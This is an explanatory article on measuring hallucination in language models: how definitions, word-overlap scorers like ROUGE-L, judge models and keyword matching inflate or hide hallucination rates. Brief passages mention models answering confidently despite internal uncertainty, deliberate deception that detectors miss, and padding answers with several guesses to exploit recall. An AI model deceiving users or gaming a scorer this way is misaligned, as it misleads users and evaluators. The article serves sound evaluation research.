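# Telling confabulation from chance word overlap when measuring hallucination in language models

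## What a hallucination score counts

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible words. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are right. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers that a scorer labels as hallucinations. The scorer can be a person, a short program that compares words, or a second language model, called a judge model.

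The rate therefore depends on both what the model said and how the scorer counted it. If the rate changes when only the scorer has changed, the difference is a scoring artefact. One source of artefacts is lexical overlap, meaning the words an answer shares with a reference text, a keyword list or the question itself. Some of this overlap consists of chance matches, which would occur even in an answer unrelated to what the scorer is meant to detect. A scorer that relies on words counts these matches as evidence.

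### Definitions that disagree

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any output that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term spread to factual errors in general. These definitions can conflict. For example, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. If the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct.

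*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorted 91 papers from five large conferences by how they defined hallucination. Of these, 40% counted any factual error, 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 21% counted departures from a source, and 4% counted self-contradiction. The choice of definition matters a good deal for abstentions, answers in which the model says that it does not know or that the thing in question does not seem to exist. A scorer that recognises only right and wrong puts an honest "I don't know" in the same category as a made-up fact. Of 24 first authors whom Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so.

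A hallucination rate can depend almost entirely on how hallucination is defined. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* compared three chatbots on questions about medical sedation and labelled 84 of 90 answers "minor confabulations", meaning they were generally accurate but simplified or incomplete. Two answers contained a moderate unsupported claim, and none was seriously misleading. The rate could therefore be reported as 93%, counting only the minor confabulations, or as 2%, counting only the moderate unsupported claims.

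The word "confabulation" in that label normally means something narrower. As *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains, confabulation in psychiatry is a false memory that fills a gap. The patient typically believes it and does not intend to deceive. The corresponding fault in a model is a hallucination that fills a gap in the model's knowledge with invented detail.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random part of a model's word choices. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The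 definition excludes mistakes that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

Their detector samples ten answers to the same question from a model and groups them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. It computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers, weighted by their probability. The entropy is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning and rises as their meanings vary more. Across 30 combinations of task and model, all using models that are now old, a question the model got wrong scored higher than one it got right about 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and entropy computed on the wording alone gave 69%.

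Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They mean an error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try, with the model never expressing doubt. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The wrong sotorasib answer, which Farquhar counts as a confabulation, is a semantic illusion under Kim's definition. Kim's confabulations include misconceptions that the model repeats under every wording, which Farquhar excludes. Confabulation rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared. Both tests also need many answers to the same question, so a score based on a single answer can't use either of them.

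### False, unsupported, invented, dishonest

People arguing about hallucination often fail to distinguish four properties of a statement. A statement is false if it disagrees with the facts. It is unsupported if a particular source, such as a document the model was given, does not back it up. It is invented if the model made up the detail rather than drawing it from its training data or instructions. It is dishonest if the model asserts it despite having information to the contrary.

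A summary can be true but unsupported, for example if it adds a correct date missing from the article. It can also be faithful to the article and still be false, if the article is mistaken. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, built a set of tests on this distinction between support and truth. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and treat factual error separately. An answer that repeats an error from the training data is therefore false but not a hallucination. Most readers would find that surprising, which is a reason to check the definition before quoting a rate.

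A model can also make up a statement that happens to be true. If it invents a birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of picking the right day, and a scorer that compares the answer with a reference will mark the lucky guess correct.

Dishonesty is the hardest of the four to detect from an answer alone. Liu and colleagues distinguish a model whose picture of the world is wrong from one that may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for the first, but their formal definition counts any visible false claim, whatever produced it. A scorer with only the text can hardly do otherwise. Asking the model the same question again does not reliably reveal dishonesty either. A 2024 blog post on semantic entropy from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, lists "deliberate" deception among the things the method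 will not catch. Evidence about honesty has to come from tests that compare a model's assertions with the knowledge it shows elsewhere.

### From one question to a percentage

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

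The choice of that question did much to determine the result. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, which has had only its first round of training, should have an error rate on such facts at least as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same model will have a far higher error rate on a test full of obscure birthdays than on a test of capital cities.

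A hallucination score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested two small models with and without an added instruction that invited "I don't know". Among the questions the models got wrong, the instruction reduced the share labelled as confabulation from 36% to 4% and raised the share labelled as expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Part of the drop in confabulation follows from the labelling rule, because a single admission of doubt under any variant removes a question from that class.

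Asking the question once gives only one of the three dates, so the test misses that they differ. If we ask three times, each answer has a different meaning, and weighting them equally gives an entropy of ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three answers. By Farquhar's standard, this looks like a confabulation.

Then a rule turns the answer into a label. An exact comparison with the reference date correctly marks all three attempts wrong. If the model had replied "sometime in autumn", the same rule would have marked a true answer wrong. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article about the Kalai paper, recommends three labels for questions with a single right answer: accurate, error and abstention.

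The last step is to divide the number of wrong answers by either all the questions or only those the model attempted. The article gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better. The newer model has the lower error rate by 49 percentage points when the errors are divided by all questions, but by only about 22 points when they are divided by attempts (76% against 54%). Dividing by all questions measures how often a question will get a false answer, while dividing by attempts, as Bang and colleagues do, measures how far a user can trust an answer the model has given.

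### When the scorer is wrong

So far the labels have been correct, but in practice a scorer makes two kinds of mistakes. A false flag is a sound answer that the scorer counts as a hallucination, and a miss is a hallucination that the scorer counts as sound. The numbers below are invented and describe a test with 1,000 answers.

| | Scorer flags the answer | Scorer passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
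| Answer is a hallucination | 120 (correct flags) | 80 (misses) | 200 |
| Answer is sound | 80 (false flags) | 720 (correct passes) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The measured rate and the true rate are both 20%, but only because the misses and the false flags happen to cancel. Two in every five flagged answers are sound, so anyone reading them for examples of invention would be misled that often.

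The luck runs out when the model changes. Let h be the true rate, s the share of hallucinations that the scorer catches (here 0.6) and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags (here 0.1). The measured rate is then

m = s·h + f·(1 − h).

Suppose a new model hallucinates in only 2% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the same scorer correctly flags 12 of the 20 hallucinations and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound answers, for a measured rate of 11%. The new model's true rate is a tenth of the old model's, but its measured rate is slightly more than half. Even a model that never hallucinated would score 10%. As the true rate falls, false flags make up a larger share of the measured rate.

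This is why testers should use control questions, which match the test questions but don't encourage invented answers. The score on these questions, where there is no confabulation to find, estimates f. If testers also estimate s from answers checked by hand, they can calculate the true rate as h = (m − f)/(s − f). This correction assumes that f and s are the same for every model, but they may differ because a model that writes longer answers gives a word-matching scorer more words to match.

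Chance overlap can push the score in either direction. A wrong answer can pass because it shares words with the reference, so the error is missed. One item in *ReFACT* (2025), a collection of scientific answers with planted errors, changes "your DNA" to "your RNA", and the rest of the sentence can stay the same. An entire answer can also be wrong while using the expected vocabulary. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a person who did not know the rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, made up a flat 15% withdrawal tax using only terms from financial regulation. ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words two texts share, can miss such errors.

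A correct answer can be wrongly flagged because it contains a listed keyword. *HalluLens* includes a question about JetPrintIMIO, a printer brand that does not exist. The question is a probe, designed to get a model to invent something. A model that replies "I know of no brand called JetPrintIMIO" has answered correctly, but a program that only searched for the name would flag the reply.

A made-up name can also match something real. If a tester invents a novelist called Anna Berg and a real novelist has that name, the test counts an accurate description of her books as a hallucination.

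Comparing meanings instead of words removes some of these errors but introduces others. For longer answers, OATML stopped using substring matching, which checks whether one text appears inside another, and had language models grade correctness instead. But Farquhar and colleagues report that their own detector wrongly flagged a confabulation when a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

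### The quarrel over "confabulation"

*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argued early on for choosing the metaphor more carefully. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) collects the reasons that have persuaded people to prefer "confabulation". The word does not concern perception, so it does not suggest that a model has senses or is conscious. It is more neutral towards people with mental illness, and it implies no malice. Healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory, so the term need not imply a disorder.

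Critics reply that "confabulation" has misleading implications of its own. According to *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, "hallucination" implies perception and "confabulation" implies an agent with some stance towards the truth, and a language model has neither. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers "shameless guesses" because, as *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, suspected an attempt to give a known fault a more innocent name. Another answered that the clinical term fits well, since a confabulating patient does not know that the story is false. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", and Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace.

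The objection that matters for measurement is that "confabulation" names a cause, that the model filled a gap in its knowledge by making something up, whereas "hallucination" names only the result. Comparing one answer with one reference gives evidence only about the result. To call the error a confabulation, a tester needs more evidence, such as repeated answers to the same question or good reason to think that the model never had the fact.

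## Short answers scored by shared words

Many hallucination tests ask short factual questions and compare each answer with a reference of a few words. A simple program can do this by measuring the word overlap between the two and labelling the answer a hallucination if the overlap is too small. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a judge model and with human readers. In one case, the program labelled 92% of a model's answers as hallucinations, while the judge model labelled 61% of the same answers.

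### How ROUGE-L works

The program used ROUGE-L, a score from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), a paper on comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, meaning the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words, the reference has m words and the answer has n words, then

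recall = L/m

precision = L/n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L/(m + n).

Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines the two. Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if its F1 was below 0.3.

In one of their examples, the question is how many episodes there were in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". The two share only the word "episodes", so F1 is 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the wrong answer passes. Any other wrong number, such as "900 episodes", would get the same score.

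Another example asks for the year *Pride and Prejudice* was published. The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." That is 12 words, and the reference is just "1813", so F1 is 2 × 1/(1 + 12), or about 0.15. The answer is correct but fails because the extra words lower its score. For a one-word reference that appears in an n-word answer, F1 is 2/(n + 1), which drops below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words. "It was first published in 1813" would therefore fail, although "It came out in 1813", which is one word shorter, would pass.

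An obvious repair is to ignore any word that already appears in the question. The wrong answer then fails as it should, because "23" and "24" have nothing in common. But the Austen sentence still has six words left ("by Jane Austen published in 1813"), so its F1 rises only to 0.29. Synonyms also remain a problem. Asked for something that a topographic map shows, a model answered "Elevation" where the reference had "Relief". Janiak and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but the score is zero.

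ROUGE-L suited its original job better. The summarisation contests that Lin describes needed only to rank summaries, and they used recall alone, which would give the Austen sentence a perfect 1. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, Lin shows that "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. That ranking is correct, but both sentences pass at a threshold of 0.3, including the one that reverses who killed whom.

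Going back to recall would remove the penalty for length, but "23 episodes" would still score 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a model can exploit recall by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one, so "1811, 1812 or 1813" would get full marks.

### The same answers under two scorers

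Janiak and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of questions: 3,610 from NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches; 3,842 from the quiz collection TriviaQA; and 4,150 from SQuAD, whose questions and answers tend to be longer. They instructed the models to answer as briefly as possible, and in half of the runs they also included five sample questions with very short answers in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal. The two tested models are old and weak by late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but ROUGE-L is calculated the same way for any model.

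The table gives the percentage of answers that each scorer accepted as correct.

| Questions and prompt | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, no samples | 24.2 | 43.2 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open, five samples | 28.1 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD, no samples | 20.2 | 25.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD, five samples | 22.0 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
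| TriviaQA, no samples | 58.8 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, five samples | 63.7 | 69.4 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

The 92% and 61% come from Mistral's answers to NQ-Open without samples, of which ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% and the judge accepted 39.0%. Both methods scored the same answers, so the 31-point gap comes from the scoring.

ROUGE-L also distorts comparisons between models. On SQuAD without samples, it makes Llama look about three and a half times as accurate as Mistral (20.2% against 5.8%), but the two are level according to the judge. This is probably because Mistral writes longer answers, so choosing between them by ROUGE-L would mostly mean choosing the terser model.

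The samples have a similar effect. Adding them raises Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE-L but lowers it from 39.0% to 35.8% by the judge. The model learned from the samples to write answers that look like the references, and this change of format raised its ROUGE-L score without a gain in knowledge.

For Llama on SQuAD with samples, ROUGE-L instead accepted more answers than the judge did (22.0% versus 18.3%), so it must have accepted at least 150 that the judge rejected. Janiak and colleagues do not explain this reversal. One plausible cause is that short answers avoid the length penalty, while SQuAD's longer references contain more words to match by chance, as with the 23 episodes. Judge models also make errors, so some of the 150 answers may have been right.

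The judge's figures have a different flaw because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. For Llama on NQ-Open, adding the samples raised refusals from 139 to 692 and the judge's hallucination rate from 57% to 71%. The share of questions with a wrong answer, excluding refusals, was 53% without the samples and 52% with them, so the 14-point rise came from the additional refusals. ROUGE-L has the same flaw, because "I don't know" rarely shares a word with the reference.

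### Which scorer agrees with people?

To find out which labels were better, Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers that Mistral gave to NQ-Open questions. The three agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge model's labels agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L.

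The paper reports these results as ratios, from which we can work out the counts. The readers labelled 70 answers as hallucinations and 130 as sound. Each scorer caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations. The judge also flagged 24 of the sound answers, while ROUGE-L flagged 100 of them. ROUGE-L therefore flagged 167 of the 200 answers, which is the main reason it caught nearly every hallucination.

When the task is to flag hallucinations, precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations. It was 67/167, or 0.401, for ROUGE-L and 67/91, or 0.736, for the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* gets this backwards in its discussion of these results, which refers to ROUGE's "high precision" and says that it fails to capture many critical errors. An earlier preprint made the mistake twice, and the published version corrected only one instance. The numbers in the table are consistent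 with one another, so the mistake is in the prose.

The choice of the 200 answers is a more serious matter. Janiak and colleagues write in an appendix that they deliberately picked cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. This can't be true of all 200. When two scorers disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination, exactly one of them is right, so over a set made up only of disagreements their shares of correct labels would add up to 100%. Here the judge was right on 86.5% and ROUGE-L on 48.5%, which add up to 135%. Given these figures, the two must have disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the answers. The main text describes a "balanced representation" of conflicting cases, which is probably closer to what happened.

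Selecting answers on which the two scorers disagree is a reasonable way to find out which to trust when they differ, and the judge clearly does better on those answers. But this selection under-represents the easy cases, where both scorers are right, so 0.401 is a poor estimate of ROUGE-L's precision on ordinary answers. When Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with the judge's labels on all the answers, its average precision ranged from 0.63 for Mistral without samples to 0.87 for Llama with them. Those figures depend on the judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong, but they suggest that ROUGE-L performs better than the human check implies.

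Other comparisons with human ratings support the same ranking. Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers and found that judge models agreed most with the raters, while most scorers based on word overlap did poorly. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers from three small models and asked whether a different pass mark would improve ROUGE-L.

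The pass mark is a convention. Janiak and colleagues say that 0.3 follows earlier work by Farquhar's group, but according to Santilli and colleagues that group applied 0.3 to a different overlap score that ignores word order, and several other papers use 0.5 for ROUGE-L. Valjakka and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found that the best were between 0.03 and 0.07, well below the usual 0.3. Even at those values, ROUGE-L's kappa with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two human readers.

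Lowering the mark can make ROUGE-L undercount hallucinations instead. With a mark of 0.03, a single shared word is enough to pass an answer of up to 65 words. On 300 answers from Mistral, ROUGE-L at that setting wrongly flagged 6 answers and missed 83 hallucinations, giving a hallucination rate of 25% where the human rate was 51%. Changing this one number can therefore make ROUGE-L greatly overestimate or underestimate hallucination, and no setting that Valjakka and colleagues tried brought it close to human agreement.

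### Longer answers and better-looking detectors

Researchers also use ROUGE-L's labels as ground truth for testing detectors, which are programs that flag likely hallucinations without using a reference answer. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

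Janiak and colleagues tested several detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L's labels as the key and once with the judge's. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, on average. Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal activity, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. For comparison, Janiak and colleagues included a detector that does nothing except measure the length of the answer. These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open without samples:

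| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE-L, measuring the length beats every real detector, and semantic entropy comes last. Under the judge, semantic entropy comes first.

ROUGE-L and many detectors both depend on answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong whether or not they are true. In the samples condition, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3. Among the detectors, Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore predict ROUGE-L's labels very well, even if it is poor at telling true answers from false ones.

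Santilli and colleagues prove that if a scorer's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, they add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no detector over another. If a third factor influences both, the errors can raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's, and a larger test will not fix this. In their experiments with four question sets, four models and eight detection methods, simple length measures were competitive when word overlap or embeddings supplied the labels, but came last when a judge model supplied them.

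The figure most often associated with *The Illusion of Progress* is a drop of up to 45.9% in detector performance. It refers to perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 in the table above. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the starting value, as most readers would expect, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already scores an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

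This was also the worst case among the established detectors. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity's score fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA it rose from 0.733 to 0.789 under the judge. The paper's conclusion describes steep drops "across all methods", but its tables contradict this. The artefact is large when a model writes long answers to questions with very short reference answers, and small or absent otherwise.

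In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On NQ-Open, the detector's AUROC against ROUGE-L's labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Repeating a sentence doesn't make it easier to tell whether it is true, so the detector had improved only at predicting ROUGE-L. Repetition lowers ROUGE-L by lowering precision. An answer made of k copies of the exact reference has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/k, so its F1 is 2/(k + 1), which just passes with five copies and fails with six.

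### Do longer answers contain more errors?

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones under the judge's labels too, so the link between length and error is not just an artefact of scoring by shared words. Janiak and colleagues asked a model for answers of different lengths to the same questions, and the judge accepted 69.7% of the briefest answers and 60.4% of the detailed ones. A longer answer makes more claims, any of which can be wrong.

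The paper's main text calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, but an appendix argues that length is not a direct cause and that some other factor produces both. The appendix gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model's output longer but usually more accurate. The experiment can't settle the question, because asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. It does show that the prompt affects whether length helps identify wrong answers. With the brief prompt, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones, but with the detailed prompt the averages were almost identical, at 197.1 for wrong answers and 196.9 for right ones.

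Valjakka and colleagues came closer to isolating how much of the effect came from the scorer. They used a judge model instructed to reject anything the reference did not support. When they removed detail beyond the basic reply from the answers, the judge's false-flag rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so more than half of its false flags had come from that detail.

### Embeddings and entailment

Two other families of scorers are designed to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with related meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore, a widely used embedding-based scorer, pairs each word of the answer with the closest word in the reference and averages the similarities. This should help with "elevation" and "relief". But "23" and "24" are also closely related, so an answer with one wrong number can still score high.

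BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L. With the most favourable pass marks, Valjakka and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.39 to 0.49 between BERTScore and human labels, almost the same range as for ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues found that BERTScore matched the judge's labels less well than ROUGE-L did. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that on HaluEval, a collection of sound and hallucinated answers, an embedding-based detector flagged 100% of the sound answers as hallucinated, compared with 7% for GPT-4o-mini. The same approach had separated the two kinds of answer perfectly on an easier set with synthetic hallucinations, so success on artificial errors did not predict performance on realistic ones.

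An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, so it can in principle distinguish 23 from 24. But a short reference supports very little. "1813" does not imply that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, so a strict entailment test rejects the 12-word sentence, as ROUGE-L does, but because it adds something true that the reference doesn't mention. The test measures whether an answer is unsupported, while the tester wants to know whether it is false. Valjakka and colleagues found that 98% to 99% of the strict test's errors were answers wrongly flagged as hallucinations. For Llama, people labelled 45% of the answers as hallucinations, while the entailment test labelled 96%.

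A scorer's training and setup affect its results. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, AlignScore, a small model trained on entailment and several related tasks, was among the scorers closest to human judgement, and its scores did not depend on length.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers six families of metrics: word overlap, embedding similarity, evaluators trained to rate consistency, a method that generates questions about a response and checks the answers, classifiers (including a judge model), and a combination of several of these. The researchers collected output from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of the tests used conversations in which the model had a source document, so a hallucination there was usually a statement the document didn't support.

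The answers from the 37 models had no human labels, so they could be used only to check whether the metrics agreed with one another, not how accurate they were. The metrics mostly disagreed. The comparison with human judgments used existing collections of responses from older systems and did not include ROUGE-L. On a weighted F1 score, which averages performance on hallucinated and sound responses in proportion to their numbers, the judge model averaged 0.74 and the combined metric 0.73, while an embedding metric got 0.66. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

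Even the embedding metric's 0.66 overstates how well it detects hallucinations. On one collection of 3,805 responses, it flagged all but one as hallucinations. Because about 82% of those responses were hallucinations, its weighted F1 was 0.74, slightly above the judge's 0.71. On a collection where only 61% were hallucinations, it again flagged all but one response, and its score fell to 0.47. A test would reveal this problem if it included enough answers that aren't hallucinations, or reported the false-flag rate separately.

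The entailment classifier had a different weakness, which was that a good score on one kind of question did not guarantee a good score on another. It scored 0.74 to 0.83 on conversations resembling its training data, but about 0.5 on HaluEval, which is no better than guessing.

Abstentions also caused problems here. Models from Google's Gemma family often declined to answer, and they scored low on the embedding metric because a refusal does not resemble the reference, but high with the judge and the entailment classifier. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a new detector, avoids both problems in its labelling. It replaces word overlap with a judge model, which first labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then reduces the three labels to two.

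## Names and keywords that match by chance

Some scorers only search an answer for particular strings, such as an author's surname, a listed keyword or the title of a publication. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It also avoids ROUGE's penalty for long answers, but a long answer is more likely to contain one of the strings by chance.

As with word overlap, a chance match can distort the score in either direction. It hides an invention when testers search for the right name, and wrongly flags an answer as invented when they search for signs of invention.

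Short strings are the most likely to match by chance. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) estimated how widely known certain scientific papers were by searching Google for each paper's title and authors. One uncited paper got 49.3 million hits because its title was "Is this tragic or comic" and its author was H. White. This result made up 60% of the average for its group of 417 little-cited papers. When the researchers dropped the highest fifth of the counts, the average fell from about 197,000 hits to 3.

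### Who wrote this paper?

In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight sciences and asked who wrote each one. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and none could search the web. The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to abstain, so the results show how often a model is wrong when it has to answer.

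A program compared each list with the true one. After it has evened out differences in accents, name order and format, two names match if they have the same surname and first initial, so "J. Smith" matches "John Smith". The program counts M matched names, H invented names and U true authors whom the model left out. Zhong and colleagues define three hallucination rates from these counts:

HR₁ = 1 − M / max(M + H, M + U)

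HR₂ = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

HR₃ = 2HU / [(M + H)U + (M + U)H]

HR₁ is the unmatched share of the longer list. HR₂, the main measure, is the share of names in the two lists combined that appear in only one of them. HR₃ is the harmonic mean of the invented share of the model's names, H/(M + H), and the omitted share of the true authors, U/(M + U), so it is zero whenever either share is zero.

| Answer | M | H | U | HR₁ | HR₂ | HR₃ | Invented share |
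|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five authors, nobody invented | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| All three authors, five invented | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Three of five authors, two invented | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No true authors, five invented | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

HR₂ gives the first answer a hallucination rate of 40% although it contains no invented names, while HR₃ gives the second a rate of zero although it contains five. The invented share in the last column measures invention best. The choice of measure made little difference here because the models invented and omitted names at nearly the same rate.

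For papers with at most two citations, HR₂ was above 0.98 for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.364 for GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for field, year, title length and number of authors, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of the citation count reduced the odds of error by 34% to 36%.

The overall averages of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.85 depend heavily on the choice of papers. The researchers sampled similar numbers of papers from most citation levels, so papers with at most two citations make up about 9% of the sample but 37% of the full collection. A random sample would have produced higher averages.

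### Common surnames

A rule that compares only surnames and initials would match Wei Wang with Wen Wang. The prompt called for abbreviated first names, so there was nothing more to compare. This problem is greatest where many researchers share a few surnames, as in China. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the author names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones. Suppose one author in 1,000 in some field is a "Y. Wang". If a model invents a Y. Wang for a paper with ten authors, the name has about a 1% chance of matching one of them.

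Long author lists make chance matches more likely because every name the model gives can match any true author. For single-author papers, the models gave 2.5 names on average, which makes 2.5 possible pairs. For papers with 11 or more authors, they gave 10 names, which makes at least 110 pairs. About 3 of those 10 names matched, compared with 0.2 of the 2.5, and some of these matches may be coincidences. Zhong and colleagues point out that longer lists have more chances for a correct match, which helps to explain why large teams had lower error rates.

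Chance matches could have had only a small effect on their results for obscure papers. Averaged over the three models, 98.1% of the names given for the least-cited papers were invented, so even if the other 1.9% all matched by accident, the measured share would be less than two percentage points too low. For the most-cited papers, the invented share was 23.9%. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, although accidental matches are probably more common for long lists and in fields with many shared surnames. The evidence that the models knew any of the most obscure papers' authors is much weaker.

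The researchers also had GPT-4o grade its own answers, and for 96.9% of the papers, GPT-4o's HR₂ was within 0.1 of the program's. This agreement shows that the program handles name formats sensibly, but it can't rule out chance matches, because a judge model would probably also accept "Y. Wang" as a match for "Yan Wang".

### Words that were really in the picture

A keyword search can also flag an answer for repeating something true. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers generated 800 images in which the thing asked about was meant to be missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge, the time on a clock or a speaker's microphone. They worded the question about each image in five ways, from neutral to coercive.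 If a badge has no readable name, any name in the answer should be an invention.

When the researchers read some of the answers, they found that their rule had flagged models for repeating other text that was visible in the image. A badge with a blurred name might still have a legible "SECURITY" on it. They gave each image a whitelist of words that a model could repeat without penalty, including "POLICE" and "ACCESS" where those words appeared. For the clock images, they also stopped counting stray numbers unless the model gave one as the time.

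Jiang and colleagues do not report the hallucination rate before and after this repair, so the size of the artefact is unknown. The whitelist can also cause missed confabulations. If a model answers that the guard's name is Security, it has made up a name, but a rule that checks only the word would pass it because "Security" is permitted.

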